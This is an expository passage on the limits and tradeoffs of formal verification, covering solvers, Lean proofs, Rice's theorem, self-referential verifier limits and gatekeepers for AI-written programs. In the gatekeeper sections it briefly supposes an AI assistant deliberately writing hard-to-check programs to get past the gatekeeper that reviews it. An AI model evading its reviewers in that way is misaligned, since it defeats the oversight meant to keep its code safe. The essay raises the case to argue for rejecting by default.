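| | Exhaustive check in a finite domain | General proof with a small checker |
|---|---|---|
| What it can state | Claims about listed objects, up to a stated size | Almost anything that mathematics can define, including claims about all sizes and unlimited time |
| Who searches | The solver | A person or an AI system |
| What failure means | A counterexample, if the search finishes | Usually only that nobody has found a proof yet |
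| Cost | The solver always finishes in principle, but the time can grow exponentially | Nobody can predict the cost of finding a proof; checking one is usually much cheaper |
| What a person must read | The formulas, the list of objects and the bound | The theorem, its definitions and axioms, and any model of the system |

The choice between the two methods often depends most on what a failure tells the auditor. Suppose an auditor asks an AI system for a Lean proof that the officers' two original rules guarantee a mutual pair. They don't, so no proof exists, and the auditor learns only that the system has not found one. A solver immediately returns the one-way loop, which the auditor can show to the company. The AI system could also prove in Lean that the claim is false, but it would have to find the loop first. It therefore makes sense to run a small bounded check before attempting a general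 proof. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the programs that Claude could not prove correct, and a user of one of these programs cannot tell from the failed proof alone whether the program contains a bug.

A general proof can still take much less work than a finite check. With eleven audits and ten officers, the problem is already hard for a typical SAT solver, and it quickly gets harder as the numbers grow. In Lean, a few lines using the pigeonhole principle settle it for any number of officers. But if the company changes a rule, the solver can simply run again, whereas someone may have to repair the proof.

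A general proof of a real system usually requires people to read much more. The 6.5 million lines of proof for Signal rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which people have to trust. That is 250 times shorter than the proof but far longer than the officers' rules. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. In one case they discuss, Claude formalised a software toolkit in Lean from a couple of short prompts, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They accept that the bugs were real but point out that such a run does not show that the code is correct, because a proof shows only that its model meets its specification.

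Specifications are often wrong even when experts have reviewed them. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can write Lean programs together with proofs. It found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the 161 entries, although CLEVER's creators had accepted all of them. An auditor of a finite-domain specification can at least look through the situations it allows, but this is rarely possible in general proof checking.

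Proved programs also depend on software that the proof does not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a verified compression program. The verified code had no memory errors, but the tests found two bugs outside the proof. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that people mean very different things when they call a system "formally verified". A vendor that uses the label should therefore publish the theorem and its assumptions, just as a bounded check should come with its bound.

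### Reducing a problem to finitely many cases

The two routes can also be combined on one problem. A general proof reduces infinitely many cases to a finite number, then a solver settles those cases and produces a certificate. An auditor could use this approach for the key to the payment system, with a general proof that checking a two-clerk company is enough and a certificate for that company.

In a much harder example from geometry, Marijn Heule and Manfred Scheucher proved in 2024 that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. A known set of 29 points contains no such hexagon, so 30 is the smallest number that works.

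The points can have any coordinates, so there are infinitely many arrangements. But whether six points form an empty convex hexagon depends only on which way certain triples turn. The path from a through b to c turns left or right depending on which side of the line through a and b the point c is on, and knowing which side of each line the points are on is enough to check whether a hexagon is convex and empty. Thirty points have 4,060 triples, so 4,060 true/false variables record everything relevant about an arrangement.

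Heule and Scheucher wrote clauses that every real arrangement of points satisfies, added clauses that exclude an empty hexagon, and ran a SAT solver for about 17,300 processor hours. The solver showed that no combination of values satisfies all the clauses. Some combinations that satisfy the first group of clauses match no real set of points, but including them does not invalidate the proof, because the solver ruled them out too.

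Ordinary solver certificates cannot show that the clauses correctly express the geometry. *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (Bernardo Subercaseaux, Wojciech Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) proves in Lean that if the formula is unsatisfiable, every set of 30 points contains an empty hexagon. The proof also justifies the symmetry breaking, which assumes, for example, that the points are numbered from left to right. The Lean proof takes the formula's unsatisfiability as an axiom, supported by solver certificates that a separate verified program checked.

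For smaller computations, a proof assistant can check both the reduction to a finite list of cases and the cases themselves. One example is the four-colour theorem, that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing all maps to a finite list of configurations, which a computer checked. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts how Georges Gonthier formalised the theorem in about 60,000 lines of Rocq in 2005. His version also runs the computation inside Rocq, so it doesn't have to assume the result as an axiom.

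### Rice's theorem

Several theorems seem to severely limit the verification of software or AI. The best known, Rice's theorem of 1953, concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever deletes a file. For any computing machine, an engineer could write a program that simulates the machine without deleting anything, then deletes a file if the machine stops. The checker could then be used to determine whether the machine stops, which no procedure can do in every case.

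This rules out a checker that is always right and always answers. A checker that sometimes returns "unknown" is still possible, and so is a proof about one particular program. The theorem also doesn't apply to a restricted language such as Cedar, because Cedar policies cannot simulate arbitrary machines.

Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A program with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so in principle a procedure can always decide whether it crashes. The theorem therefore does not apply to the properties that Claude proved for the open-source libraries, where the obstacle had always been the effort required. AI has reduced that effort for many useful programs, but no AI system can decide every case that the theorem covers.

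### A program that asks about itself

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a result that sounds more threatening to AI verification. They consider a system that receives a program and answers "always stops", "does not always stop" or "don't know", and they define three terms:

- The system is accurate if it never gives a false answer. It may answer "don't know".
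- A group of people trust the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- The system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every case for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that no system can have all three properties. For a system A that always answers, the proof needs only one short program:

```
program G:
    if A answers "always stops" about G:
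        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

If A answered "always stops" about G, G would loop forever, making the answer false. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer, so G stops. People who trust A can conclude from this argument that G stops, but A cannot give that answer.

The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or run forever on some questions. In this proof, G takes a program P and a record T of A's run on P. If T is genuine and ends with the answer "always stops", G runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns something different from P's result. G stops on every input if A is accurate. If some genuine record T of A's run on G ended with "always stops", G's result on (G, T) would differ from itself. No such record can exist, so A never gives that answer about G.

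The human advantage in this proof comes from assuming that A is accurate, which lets people conclude that G stops. By the paper's own definition, this trust may be mistaken. A can correctly answer that G stops if A is accurate, but answering without that condition would make its own answer false. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is generally superior.

The theorem also applies to a system that answers "always stops" only when it has a Lean proof. Such a system can never certify the program G built from it, although people who trust Lean can see that G stops. A stronger system could certify G, but it could not certify the program built from itself in the same way.

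A finite domain or a time limit makes every question decidable, but finding the answer can still take a long time. For any number T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not stop within T steps. An accurate, deterministic system must answer "don't know" about this program unless it runs for almost T steps itself, although people who trust the system can prove the answer in a few lines. Panigrahy and Sharan derive a similar result for whether one point in a finite graph can be reached from another.

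The paper extends the theorem to other properties, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state, under some further conditions on the system. It acknowledges that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. None of the libraries that Claude verified calls its own verifier, so the construction does not affect those proofs. It could matter if an AI agent wrote programs that called the system reviewing them. A cautious reviewer could reject any program it cannot certify, including one built this way.

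### Finite rulebooks

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) proves a theorem about a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI assistant writes and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for what it permits and another for what it forbids, and every verdict needs evidence that a program can check in finite time. A Lean proof is such evidence, so the theorem applies to general proof checking.

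| Rule | Can the evidence identify every violation? | Can it identify every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never performs a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| What the program publishes does not depend on a secret | No | No |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first T steps only | Yes | Yes, but some programs take about T steps to check |

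A gatekeeper can prove that a program performs a forbidden action by recording the run up to that point, but to clear a program, it needs a proof about everything the program will ever do. Consider a program that tries every even number above 2 in turn and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which Pérez-Acle lists as an open problem. Tests of up to a million steps reveal no forbidden action, but they don't settle the conjecture.

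Some secrecy violations also leave no conclusive evidence. If a program publishes different words for two secrets, the two outputs prove the leak. But if it publishes a word for one secret and nothing for the other, an observer cannot always tell whether the second run is slow or will never publish anything.

Pérez-Acle also shows that lengthening the rulebook never completes the list of compliant programs. Any n-bit rulebook that permits only compliant programs leaves out a compliant program of about n bits. AI-written proofs can still extend the list one program at a time. For example, a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would clear the program above.

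A gatekeeper can be useful without classifying every program. Pérez-Acle proves when a checkable list can contain everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing it must refuse. A company could require the assistant to submit a proof with each program and reject any program without one. This would exclude some safe programs, but the assistant can often rewrite them. For example, if the Goldbach program is changed to stop after the first thousand numbers, the gatekeeper can easily clear it by running it to the end.

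Pérez-Acle also ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs and is not typical. Random programs differ from those that AI assistants write, so the simulations cannot show how often a real gatekeeper would encounter a hard case. An assistant trying to get past the gatekeeper could also write hard cases on purpose, which is a good reason to reject by default.

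### Certainty against scope

Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposes a broader limit that covers AI systems of every kind. For a system M with a set of possible inputs I and a set of possible outputs O, it defines two quantities:

- Certainty, C(M), is 1 minus the highest probability of error on any single input.
- Scope, S(M), is K(I) + K(O), where K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

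Floridi conjectures that C(M) × S(M) ≤ k for every sufficiently expressive system M, where C(M) is the system's certainty, S(M) is its scope, and k is a universal constant between 0 and 1. If this holds, any system with a scope greater than k would sometimes be wrong. Floridi leaves the question open but suspects that the conjecture will turn out to be an empirical regularity, not a theorem.

The formula does not capture the idea well. Program lengths are whole numbers of bits, so a system with a certainty of 1 would need a scope of zero. This would exclude the verified SAT solvers and proof assistants that Floridi gives as examples of high certainty. A larger k would not help. A calculator that handles only an arbitrary list of a million sums can always be right, although the list may take millions of bits to describe. The set of all possible texts has a very short description, so K does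 not measure how varied the inputs are.

Certainty has a similar problem. For a deterministic system, C is 1 if every answer is right and 0 if any answer is wrong. A deterministic chatbot that gets even one question wrong satisfies the inequality whatever its scope, so the formula doesn't describe a gradual tradeoff for deterministic systems.

Floridi also cites the tradeoff between expressive power and speed that Levesque and Brachman described. That tradeoff concerns the work of finding an answer, and a proof checker avoids most of this work because someone else has done the search. AI-written proofs are evidence against a strong version of the conjecture, since the same small kernel can check a theorem about prime numbers and a theorem about messaging software.

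The informal idea is more convincing for tasks without a formal specification. Floridi defines certainty by comparing each output with a correct answer, Spec(x), but nobody can write down Spec(x) for a request such as "give this patient good advice". For such tasks, Floridi recommends surrounding a small verified core with broader, less certain components. A language model that writes proofs for Lean's kernel to check already works this way, but only for questions that someone has stated formally.
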